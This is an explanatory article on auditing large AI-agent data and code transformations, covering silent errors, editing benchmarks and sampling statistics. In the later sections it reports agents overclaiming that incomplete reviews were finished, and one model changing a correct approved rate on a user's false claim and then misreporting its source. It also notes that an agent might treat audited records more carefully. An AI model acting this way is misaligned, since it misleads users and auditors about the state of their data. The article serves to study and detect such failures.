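# Auditing bulk data and code transformations made by AI agents

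## What a bulk transformation is and when an error in it is silent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs, editing files and querying databases. Organisations now use agents for bulk transformations, which turn a large body of records or code into a new version that is too large for people to read in full. The material might be every customer record a bank holds or every source file of a program. The agents may finish in a day, but someone then has to decide whether to rely on the result and can look at only a small part of it.

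Some of these jobs rewrite records in place, such as by putting addresses into one format, sorting complaints into categories, or filling in amounts from scanned invoices. Others migrate a database by moving its records into a system with different tables, field types and rules, which may require splitting a field or merging tables. With code, refactoring rearranges a program without changing its behaviour, and porting rewrites it in another programming language. Anthropic (2026) reports that the agents that ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, produced a million lines in less than two weeks.

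### One program for everything, or one output at a time

An agent that has to convert ten million dates will normally write a short program and run it on all of them. A bug in that program causes the same kind of error in every record that meets the triggering condition and leaves the rest correct. A person can check the program by reading it, which isn't feasible for the output, but many bugs look harmless in code. Once someone finds the bug, searching for the triggering condition usually turns up every record it damaged.

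Summarising ten million complaint letters is different, because no short program can do it. The model has to write each summary itself, so there is no single program to inspect. Any summary could contain an error, and finding one gives little guidance on where the next one is. Database research has built this approach into queries. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems in which a language model filters, joins and aggregates unstructured data.

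Many jobs mix the two. In a code port, agents write each file separately but follow a common rulebook, so a bad rule acts much like a bug in a program, even though a model wrote every line. When the same mistake appears in many files, Anthropic advises engineers to add a sentence to the rulebook and regenerate the batch rather than fix the files individually. Errors that occur together because they share an origin are called common-cause errors.

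### Ten million customer records

In a hypothetical case, a company's agents rewrite 10,000,000 customer records. They write a program to transform the structured fields, and for the free-text notes a model reads each record and generates the new entry. The result contains 200 wrong records, so the error rate, the share of records the transformation got wrong, is 20 per million.

Of the 200, 150 are among the 5,000 records of a single branch office. Staff there typed dates day-first, so 03/04/2021 meant 3 April, but the program read it month-first, as 4 March. Suppose about 415 of the branch's records have dates in this style and the others spell out the month. A date such as 25/04/2021 can be read only one way, since there is no month 25, and 04/04/2021 is the same date either way. That leaves 132 days of a 365-day year, or 36%, on which swapping the day and month gives a different but valid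 date, and 36% of 415 is about 150.

Real software has behaved exactly like this. Gorelli (2022), in *PDEP-4*, a proposal to change how the Python data library pandas reads dates, gave a column of two entries, 12-01-2000 and 13-01-2000. Pandas turned them into 1 December and 13 January, switching format halfway down the column with no warning or error. The library has since adopted the stricter rule that Gorelli proposed: it guesses a format from the first entry and applies it to all the rest, so an entry like 13-01-2000 now fails openly if the guess was month-first. (A column in which no day exceeds 12 would still slip through, and users can still ask for the old flexible reading.)

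The other 50 errors are scattered over the remaining 9,995,000 records. In some, the model changed an amount, so that a credit limit of 1,500 became 15,000. In others, it attached a detail to the wrong customer, such as someone else's telephone number. The error rate is 3% in the branch office's records and about 5 per million in the rest. The branch office has only 0.05% of the records but three quarters of the errors. An auditor does not know any of this at the start.

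### Silent errors, oracles and checks

All 200 are silent errors. A silent error is a wrong output that is well formed and triggers no crash, warning or failed check when the transformation makes it. 4 March is a valid date, and 15,000 is a valid credit limit. *RITE* (2026), a study of agents in online retail, describes much the same category, values that fit the expected format and raise no exception but are wrong. It lists typical forms such as a near-duplicate in place of the right item, a shifted number, an attribute that has drifted and an out-of-date value. The term can be confused with an older one, because the standard taxonomy of computer failures, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.), uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all and calls a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

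Agents often fail silently. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which one data-analysis agent had scored zero on benchmark tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined the tables without specifying how their rows matched, and got a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. An agent's own explanation isn't enough to confirm that its result is right. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent reports excluding trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them.

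An error that causes a crash is much easier for an auditor to detect than a silent one. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), experts graded an agent's runs on physics simulations. On one task, all five runs of the basic version contained silent errors and would have returned plausible but wrong results. On another, runs with stronger models had two errors, both of which stopped the simulation, so the agent could see the failure and try again.

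Calling an output wrong requires an oracle, the testing literature's word for whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a specification, an expert or the old system. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. The old database can't be the oracle for the branch office's dates, because it contains only the ambiguous string 03/04/2021. The oracle has to be a paper form, a clerk who remembers the convention, or the customer.

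Oracles like these are slow and expensive, so auditors run cheaper checks first and consult the oracle only about the outputs those checks flag. A check's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a wrong output, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a correct one. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged outputs are correct. For example, a check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, run over the ten million records, flags 180 of the 200 wrong records and 99,998 correct ones. Someone then has to review about 557 flagged records for each error found.

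### The error rate depends on what one counts

The "twenty per million" error rate is measured in records. If each record has 20 fields and each wrong record has one wrong field, the same 200 errors come to one per million fields. If the company keeps the records in 2,000 files of 5,000, with the branch office's records in a file of their own, the errors affect at most 51 files, or 2.6%. These rates are equally correct, but a contractual guarantee of "99.99% accuracy" means very little unless it names the unit.

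Clinical researchers have struggled for decades to measure error rates consistently. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite the standard definition, the number of errors divided by the number of data values inspected, and note that differences in how people count can still change the result by a factor of two or more. The difference between the error rate per field and the error rate per record is much larger. Shewade, Vidhubala and colleagues (2017), in *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry*, had two people independently type in each paper questionnaire from a tobacco survey in India, then compared the versions. On the 160-field form for individuals, they found errors in an average of 0.7% of fields and 24% of records.

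The two figures together also carry information about how the errors lie. If every field went wrong independently with probability *p*, the share of *k*-field records with at least one error would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.007 and *k* = 160 this gives about 68%, which is a rough figure because the inputs are rounded averages over districts. The survey's 24% is far lower, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain districts or questionnaires. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports an extreme case at one study site, where 44% of subjects but only 1.5% of variables had an entry error. The affected subjects had about 35 errors each.

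Errors can also be measured in money. A wrong birthday and a credit limit with an extra zero each count as one bad record, but only the credit limit is likely to cost the company money. For the American food-assistance programme, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) gives an official payment error rate of 11.68%. This rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments, excluding errors below $54, as a share of the dollars issued. It does not mean that 11.68% of households received the wrong amount. Financial auditors have a sampling method for measuring errors in money, called monetary unit sampling, which leads to a conclusion in amounts of money, according to ACCA's *Audit sampling*.

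Whatever the unit, the denominator should come from the input, because a record lost during the transformation can't be counted in the output. In autumn 2020, Public Health England's reported figures omitted 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests over about a week, reportedly because a data file had exceeded its maximum size (Computer Weekly, *Technical glitch causes nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases to go unreported*, 2020). An auditor who checked only the published cases could have found no errors.

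### Intended changes, old mistakes and loud failures

A transformation is supposed to change things, so a difference between old and new is no proof of error. The instructions usually settle whether a change is correct, but sometimes they can't. Suppose an agent merges two records as duplicates because they share a surname, an initial and an address. This suits the marketing department, which wants to send one letter per household. But the billing department has separate contracts with a mother and her daughter, and the merge has lost one of them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's or user's oracle, or standard of correctness, may differ from another's. Setting a blunt rule in advance can resolve such disagreements. In a port from Python to TypeScript that Anthropic describes, the engineer in charge treated any change in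 behaviour as a bug. The drawback is that this rule counts accidental improvements as errors.

A transformation's error rate should not include mistakes that were already in the data. If a clerk typed 1978 for 1987 years ago and the agent carries 1978 across, the record is wrong but the agent copied it correctly. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle that treats the existing code as correct will catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. A harder case is a pair of old mistakes that cancelled out. Suppose the old system stored some dates the wrong way round and its display screen swapped them back. The agent copies the stored dates faithfully, the new screen shows them as stored, and customers see wrong birthdays for the first time. The result is flawless as a copy of the database but broken as a replacement for the system people used, so the company has to decide which of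 the two it ordered.

A loud failure is one that triggers a crash, a warning or a failed check. A single setting can determine whether the same fault is loud or nearly silent. By default, the date function in pandas raises an exception when it meets an invalid date, but a user can set it to insert a blank and continue. Some warnings are produced but never read. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models. In one incident, a component failed to find a file and ran in a cruder mode for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the log entry. Wu counts this as a silent failure because no usable signal reached a person. Under the definition above, it is loud because a warning existed. This stricter definition of "silent" is more useful to an auditor, since an unread warning only needs to be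 read, while a truly silent error needs a new check.

### Why nobody can read everything

In Wu's system, people caught roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output, while all 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. Checking by eye is workable for a personal assistant that sends a few messages a day, but people cannot check ten million records that way.

The survey in India gives a realistic pace. Shewade and colleagues report that entering a 17-field household form twice took a median of 30 seconds. At that pace, ten million customer records would take 300 million seconds, or about 83,000 hours, which is 46 years of work for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Reading is faster than typing, so perhaps 10 seconds per record would be enough, but that still comes to 15 years. At 10 seconds a line, a million lines of code would take about 2,800 hours.

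A company with enough money could hire 46 people for a year to check the records, but they would miss some errors. Outside the branch office only one record in 200,000 is wrong, so a reader spending 30 seconds on each would go most of a working year between errors. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. At those rates, readers would miss 33 to 60 of the 200 wrong records, and they would probably miss more because these errors are so rare.

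Retyping all the data and comparing the two versions would not make the plan work. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) had 412 undergraduates look for errors planted in 20 data sheets. Double entry beat every other method, but its users still made errors. When they did, they had made the two entries match, sometimes by adding a new mistake. In the clinical studies pooled by Garza and colleagues, double entry left 0.14% of fields wrong. At that rate, 200 million fields would contain 280,000 typing errors, mixed in with the 200 real ones.

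Auditors therefore combine methods that each look at a part of the output or at one property of the whole:

- Random sampling has people check records drawn by lot and infer the error rate of the whole from what they find.
- Directed sampling spends the same effort on records that seem likely to be wrong, such as those with ambiguous dates.
- An AI reviewer is a model that compares outputs with their inputs and flags the ones that look wrong.
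- An invariant check tests a property that must hold if the transformation is right, for instance that all balances add up to the same total before and after.
- Differential testing runs the old and the new system on the same inputs and examines every difference between their outputs.
- A provenance log records, for each output, the input, code, model, instructions and steps that produced it, so that one discovered error can lead to others with the same origin.
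- To estimate the residual errors, those still present after every check, auditors can plant seeded errors on purpose and count how many the checks catch, or compare what independent checks found.

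## The errors AI models make when they rewrite documents and data

When a model writes each output itself, an auditor needs to know roughly how often it makes errors and what kind. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from April 2026, measured this for 19 language models editing documents in 52 fields, from accounting ledgers and recipes to crystallography, music notation and Python code. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the situation the benchmark is meant to represent, in which a user hands an AI system a series of changes to an important file and rarely checks between steps.

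### Making an edit and then undoing it

The obvious way to grade an edit is to compare it with a correct version, but then someone has to write a correct version for every task in every field. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. One instruction might tell the model to split a ledger into separate files by expense category, and a second would tell it to merge the files again. A perfect model would end up with the ledger it started from. (Some edits destroy information, such as the original order of the entries, so the instructions have the model save that information in a separate file.)

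If *s* is the original document, *M* the model, and *x*→ and *x*← the forward and inverse instructions, one round trip is

$$t = M(s; x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t; x^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s})$$

The reconstruction score runs from 0 to 100%. For each field, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that splits a document into meaningful parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and compares those. A changed quantity therefore lowers the score, but a cosmetic layout change should not. General-purpose measures of text similarity agreed poorly with these scores, and an AI judge agreed only a little better.

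In the main experiment, a model made ten round trips on the same document, or 20 interactions. The documents were 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant files. Each document had five to ten different pairs of edits, which the model worked through in turn. Each instruction started a new session, so the model had no memory of earlier edits. It received the document as the previous step had left it.

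### How much of the document survived

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two interactions and 71.5% after 20. The average loss after 20 interactions was about 25% for the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Microsoft gives a range of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models. GPT 4o, from November 2024, kept only 14.7%, so models had improved greatly in 16 months. But in a test extended to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 fell below 60% and was still losing content at the end.

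Scores fell more on longer documents. In a separate test of GPT 5.4 in five fields, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3% after two interactions and 91.4% after 20. Documents of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1% and 59.9%. After two interactions, scores didn't fall steadily with size (6,000-token documents scored 98.7%, higher than the shortest ones), so the effect of size is less certain for a single edit than for many. Irrelevant files also lowered scores mainly in later interactions. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 points after 20.

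All four GPT models that were given tools for reading files, writing files and running Python programs did worse with the tools than without them. GPT 5.4's score dropped from 94.3% to 89.2% after two interactions and from 71.5% to 68.3% after 20. It split its edits about evenly between running code and writing the files out itself.

Python files were the main exception, with an average loss below 1%, according to Microsoft. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, documents with repeated patterns and many numbers generally survived better than ordinary prose, although the effects were small. Business records are still at risk. The "structured records" category averaged 91.5%, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering and 95.6% for code and configuration. Only everyday documents scored lower, at 89.9%.

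GPT 5.2 did somewhat worse on edits that split, merged or classified content than on edits that changed short strings of text. Its average score fell from 94.0% for edits that required one kind of operation to 82.6% for those with five. Database migrations involve a lot of splitting and merging, which is one more reason to have the agent write a program for the structured fields instead of rewriting them itself.

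### A few large failures did most of the damage

The average loss after two interactions was 5.7%, but it was not spread evenly across documents as small mistakes. In every model, most of the loss came from critical failures, which the researchers defined as single round trips in which a document lost at least ten points.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure after 2 interactions | Runs with a critical failure after 20 interactions | Share of total loss from critical failures |
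|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

After one round trip with GPT 5.4, about 14 documents in 100 had lost ten points or more. The rest had lost less, and many rounds were close to perfect. In the study, stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but they had critical failures later and less often.

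Damage concentrated in a few documents can easily mislead a reviewer who opens only a handful of outputs. The reviewer will probably see near-perfect documents and decide that the model is careful, even though it has ruined a fifth of another document. For the same average loss, concentrated damage is harder to find in a small sample than evenly spread damage, but easier to recognise once someone opens an affected file.

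The auditor also needs to know whether content has gone missing or has changed. For 38 of the 52 fields, the researchers could count elements such as ledger entries before and after a round trip. With *n* entries in the original, *m* in the reconstruction and a score of *s* (now as a fraction), they split the loss as follows:

$$\text{coverage} = \min(m/n,\ 1), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{corruption} = \text{coverage} - s$$

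If a model returns 97 entries from a ledger of 100 and scores 0.90, three of the ten points lost are due to deletion and seven to corruption. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Counting the entries would reveal the three missing ones but none of the altered ones, so auditors who rely on row counts would miss the alterations. The split between deletion and corruption can also mislead, because if a model drops three entries and invents three others, the count is still right and the whole loss looks like corruption. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, the gap between models was smaller, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. Both methods show a difference in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

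### What this implies for a single pass

DELEGATE-52 puts one document through 20 edits, whereas most bulk jobs process each record once. Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test and says deployed systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools.

The score after two interactions is the closest to a single pass, but it still covers two edits. If the forward and inverse edits each did the same amount of harm independently, GPT 5.4's 94.3% would imply

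$$\sqrt{0.943} \approx 0.971$$

per edit, a loss of about 3%. Nobody can confirm that split from the scores, because they show only the combined effect. All the damage might have come from the inverse edits, in which case the single pass was clean.

The 3% could also be too low. If the model files an expense under the wrong category and then merges the files again, the mistake disappears and the score is perfect. A model that carries out only part of an instruction also has less to undo. In a sample of 12,409 steps chosen to cover the full range of scores, an AI judge classed 16.7% as partly executed. The score measures how well content survives, so it can't establish that the model did what the user asked.

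Scaling down from the result after 20 interactions doesn't work either. If every round trip had preserved 94.3% of the document, ten would have left about 56%, but GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%. Repetition seems to be part of the reason. In one comparison, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated the same edit and its inverse ten times, and 67% when the edits varied. A bulk job also applies the same instruction repeatedly, but to millions of different records. Each edit therefore resembles a first round trip, and the job doesn't benefit from the smaller losses that come with repeating an edit on the same document.

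*TeXFix-Bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence about single passes. In it, models repaired source files that would no longer compile into a finished document. The typical repair was faithful, with a median similarity of 1.0 to the intended text for every model. But between 13.6% and 18.5% of the repairs that compiled, depending on the model, fell below 0.95, which means they had lost or altered a material part of the text. These repairs fixed the compilation error but introduced damage that triggered no error. The share of damaged repairs depends heavily on the cutoff, and at 0.99 it is 26.9% to 35.5%. Llama-4 Maverick had the third-highest rate of successful compilation and the worst record of preserving the text, so someone who picked a model on compilation alone could easily pick a destructive one. As in DELEGATE-52, most outputs were fine and a minority were badly damaged, but here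 the damage occurred in a single pass rather than over 20 edits to the same document.

### Whether better editing tools would help

The most specific objection to DELEGATE-52 concerns its tools. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the commenter simonw argued that the file tools forced the model to read a whole document and write it all out again, which experienced users already avoid. Many coding agents replace only the passage that has to change. The models tested could have done this by running Python, but had no dedicated tool for it. Another commenter, who develops coding agents, doubted that replacing passages is any more accurate than rewriting the file. Others noted that the study has no human baseline, so it's unclear how well a person would do on the same 20 edits.

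*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tests this disagreement on changes to the configuration files that control running software. Claude Sonnet 5 did well when it rewrote whole files, but its results varied from run to run in 6 of 83 cases. In a second approach, models wrote patches, which list the lines to remove and add, for a separate program to apply. Strict programs rejected most of the patches, usually because of wrong line numbers. A widely used lenient program accepted nearly all of them, but 14.0% of the patches it applied landed in the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring line, and the program reported no error.

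In the third approach, the model only named a field and its new value, and a program changed that one spot in the file. This approach misapplied none of the changes in the main test, though in a separate set of deliberately awkward cases it edited the wrong line when a field was defined by reference to another. So simonw is right that the method of editing matters a lot, but the safety of a targeted edit depends on the program finding the correct place to make it. With customer records, the model would propose a new telephone number and ordinary code would write it into the right field. The proposed number could still be wrong, but the model would not retype the credit limit next to it.

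None of these percentages should be read as the error rate of a real bulk job. The hypothetical company's 50 scattered errors in about ten million records would be a far lower error rate than any of them. A far lower rate is plausible, because customer notes are much shorter than DELEGATE-52's documents and usually need simpler changes. But a benchmark with 83 files is too small to distinguish five errors per million from 500 per million, so the company has to measure the rate on its own output.

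### Silent errors in data analysis

An agent that writes queries and programs doesn't retype the data, so its typical errors are different. It may choose the wrong table, filter out the wrong rows or join two tables incorrectly, and the computer then runs the faulty instructions exactly as written. DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its own plans repeatedly, made the 405 silent errors that Yan and colleagues counted across 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks.

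The RADAR system makes the agent declare the inputs and settings of each operation, and checks them against its own records of the data. Suppose the agent filters a table for the country "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the values in that column, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If it has only a preview of the column, it lets the query run, because "United States" might appear further down. RADAR also blocks joins between two multi-row tables unless the agent specifies how the rows match or confirms that the result should include every combination of rows.

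With RADAR, silent errors fell 28.6%, from 405 to 289. The agent also failed to deliver anything only 24 times, down from 84, so the improvement didn't come from refusing hard tasks. Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Among the answers that the agents delivered, wrong transformations (such as bad joins) fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows or source, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most common kind. That makes sense, because a program can check whether a value exists in a column, but it is much harder to check whether an existing value is the wrong one to use. The branch office's dates are the same sort of problem.

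Giving the agent evidence from the source data at the start prevented at least as many silent errors as the checks did. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks and feedback, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they restored the checks but started the agent with only file names and similar details, instead of evidence from tables or documents, it made 409 silent errors, slightly more than DS-STAR.

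The researchers audited only the runs that scored zero. They assigned each silent error to one of five categories (wrong scope, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated data) and classed the rest of these runs as other failures. They don't report whether people or a model did the sorting. One of the benchmarks gives partial credit, so an answer with one wrong column could have scored above zero and not been audited. The true number of silent errors is therefore probably higher for both systems. The reduction is still good evidence that the checks help, but 28% of RADAR's delivered answers were silently wrong on these tasks, and a rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable in a bulk job.

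### Office files and newer models

The DELEGATE-52 results only cover models up to early 2026. Studies from the second half of the year cover newer agents and show which kinds of silent error remain, but most use different tasks and measures, so they can't show how much the error rate has fallen.

Some errors come from the file format. A Word document is a compressed archive of text files, and in *WordInferBench* (2026) some agents unpacked the archive, edited the text inside and repacked it. The edit could look correct while references elsewhere in the archive no longer matched, and Word might then reject the file or silently discard the changes. Another agent, trying to make a plain scatter plot, used chart code 74, which adds lines and markers, instead of -4169. Agents also changed the outer formatting of a table but left the styles of individual cells unchanged.

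In *DocOps* (2026), agents made edits that looked fine locally but left stale or misplaced pages in the finished document. Some edits also destroyed formulas or validation rules. Losing a validation rule is particularly harmful because the rule might have flagged someone's later mistake.

Failure counts in such studies need careful interpretation because some reported errors can be errors in the test. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark of Office edits, reports an inspection of rejected files. In one file, the agent had entered the exact approved value, but the automatic checker had compared it with a rounded one. In another, the agent had expressed an exclusion without the particular wording that the checker required.

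An agent can also leave part of a job undone and report that it's finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review large collections of text or code that contained planted problems, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left 128 of their 200 reviews incomplete and explicitly overclaimed in 87 of those (68%). Skipped work is easier to trace when an agent rewrites records than when it reviews them, because unprocessed records remain unchanged. Still, an agent's statement that it has handled every record is weak evidence, and comparing record identifiers in the input and output takes little effort.

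Finally, agents can damage correct work when someone tells them it's wrong. In one case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user pasted a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the governing record, the approved rate was 0.92 and only the external Treasury feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change the rate anyway, checked that the new number was in the file, and told the user that the new rate reflected the live Treasury figure. The study found a broader pattern, which it calls "confessed destructive correction", in 35.18% of that model's runs.

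This means false alarms can do worse than waste reviewers' time. The quick check on the ten million customer records flagged hundreds of correct records for every wrong one. If the company sends all the flagged records back to an agent and says they contain errors, the agent may well "fix" some of the correct ones, adding new silent errors after the check has already run. The company would do better to check each flagged record against the source first and let the agent change only those that are wrong.

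## What a random sample of records can prove

The company with ten million rewritten customer records has to measure the error rate in its own output, and the simplest way is to check a random sample. Suppose a computer picks 3,000 records at random, people compare each one with its source, and they find no errors. A clean sample like this can still miss rare errors. If 200 of the ten million records are wrong, a random sample of 3,000 will miss all of them about 94% of the time.

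### The chance of drawing at least one error

If a share *p* of the records is wrong, a single random draw picks a correct record with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all pick correct records with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.00002 and *n* = 3,000, this is 5.8%. To find the sample size that gives a chance *C* of at least one error, set the expression equal to *C* and solve for *n*:

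$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

For a 95% chance of drawing one of the 200 wrong records, this gives about 149,800 records.

The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same record twice, which nobody does in practice. If *D* of the *N* records are wrong and the auditor draws *n* different ones, the exact chance of a clean sample is the number of samples that contain only correct records, divided by the number of all possible samples:

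$$\binom{N-D}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

This version requires slightly fewer records, just under 149,000. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 1,240 hours, or eight months of one person's work. On average, the sample would contain three of the 200 errors.

The table gives sample sizes for other error rates, using the simpler formula. The last column is for reviewers who recognise only 70% of the wrong records they look at.

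| Error rate | Wrong records in 10 million | Sample for a 95% chance of drawing an error | Sample for a 99% chance | Sample for a 95% chance of recognising one, at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 459 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,279 |
| 100 per million | 1,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 42,795 |
| 10 per million | 100 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 427,961 |

When errors become ten times rarer, the sample has to be ten times larger. The total number of records hardly matters unless the sample includes a large share of them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) uses the same formula to catch AI services that secretly run a cheaper model than the one they sell. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a test detects only 1% of the cheating, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching it, even if the service answers billions of requests a day.

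Many auditors check a fixed percentage instead. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training AI safety filters, the project leads re-examined at least 15 of every 100 items, partly to give the annotators feedback. As a way to measure errors, a fixed percentage gives too little protection in small batches and wastes effort in large ones. If 16 items in a batch of 100 were wrong, a random sample of 15 would miss them all almost 6% of the time. In a batch of ten million records, a 15% sample would mean checking 1.5 million. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which 4% of the items in each batch are defective. If a batch passes when a 10% sample contains no defects, 81% of such batches pass when they have 50 items, and under 2% pass when they have 1,000.

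### The upper bound from a clean sample

An auditor doesn't know *p*, so the calculation has to run the other way. Given a clean sample of *n*, the auditor looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would have been only 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

$$p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

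The clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.1%, or about 10,000 wrong records. The exact formula gives 9,981, and the finite-population version differs by only a record or two. So the company can't rule out an error count 50 times the real one.

*Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound For a Fraction* (2009, reapproved 2023), from the technical standards organisation ASTM, covers samples in which the inspector finds nothing wrong. In one example, a sample of 200 items from a batch of 5,000 contains no defective items, which gives a 90% upper confidence bound of 57 defective items in the batch. The standard also shows that ruling out even a single error takes a very large sample. If exactly one record is wrong, a random sample of 95% of the records has a 95% chance of including it, so to be 95% confident that none of the ten million is wrong, the company would have to check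 9.5 million.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If the true error rate were 0.1% or higher, a random sample of 3,000 records would be free of errors at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular job's error rate is below 0.1%. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* argues that such a reading confuses the reliability of the procedure before the data are collected with what one can conclude from a single interval afterwards.

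The bound is also a poor estimate of the error rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior, a distribution describing what people believed before the trial. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, their estimate after the 167 patients is 0.022%.

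The company could do the same if it had a record of similar jobs. If its prior knowledge was equivalent to having found about one wrong record in 50,000, or 20 per million, then 3,000 clean records would lower the estimate only to about 19 per million. But someone has to justify the prior. Winkler and colleagues found that even the standard priors meant to express ignorance gave very different answers when the sample contained no events.

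Using the upper bound as if it were an estimate can make a decision less cautious. With the automatic check described earlier, people have to review about 557 flagged records for each error they find. If the company tries to be cautious by planning with the upper bound of 0.1% as its error rate, it will expect to review only about 12 per error.

Errors in the sample raise the bound. The same exact binomial method gives a bound of about 4.7/*n* for one error and 6.3/*n* for two, compared with about 3/*n* for none. The usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a margin based on the bell curve, fails when errors are this few. For a clean sample its margin is zero, as if the sample had proved the output perfect.

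### Four premises behind the bound

When an auditor calculates from a clean sample that the error rate is below 0.1%, the calculation assumes that every record could be drawn, that the draw was random, that the output was final before the draw, and that the reviewer recognises errors.

The American accounting regulator's standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, and the Australian standard from AUASB both require that every item have a chance of selection. An auditor of a bulk transformation can easily break this rule by accident, for example by drawing from the main table when archived customers are in another one, or from an export that stopped partway through. If the branch office's 5,000 records hadn't been loaded yet, the bound would not apply to them, even though they contain three quarters of the errors. The auditor should therefore draw from a complete list of record identifiers and state which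 records the list covers.

People are also bad at drawing records randomly. They take records from the top of the file or choose ones that look interesting. PCAOB accepts "haphazard" selection as a way to get a representative sample, but ASTM's formulas require a probability sample, one drawn by chance with known selection probabilities. Drawing whole files is a subtler mistake. Errors affect at most 2.6% of the company's files, so an auditor who picks one file at random and reads all 5,000 records in it has at most a 2.6% chance of finding an error. Drawing 5,000 records separately from the whole collection raises that chance to 9.5%. If the auditor draws records individually, the bound on the overall error rate holds even when the errors are concentrated in one subgroup, but the auditor can't use it to identify that subgroup.

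The output must also be final before anyone draws the sample. An agent that knows which records people will inspect could treat those more carefully or correct them afterwards. Guo and colleagues deal with a similar problem by making the provider commit cryptographically to details of each answer before it learns which requests are part of the audit. A company can more simply store a cryptographic hash of the output, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, before generating the random numbers.

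This premise also fails when everyone is honest. Suppose the sample of 3,000 contains three errors and the agent fixes only those three. The sample is now clean, but the estimated error rate in the unchecked records is still 0.1%, or about 10,000 errors. If the company instead fixes the cause and reruns the job, the new output needs a new sample. The company also can't keep drawing new samples until one comes up clean. At an error rate of 0.1%, each sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of being clean, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten samples will be clean.

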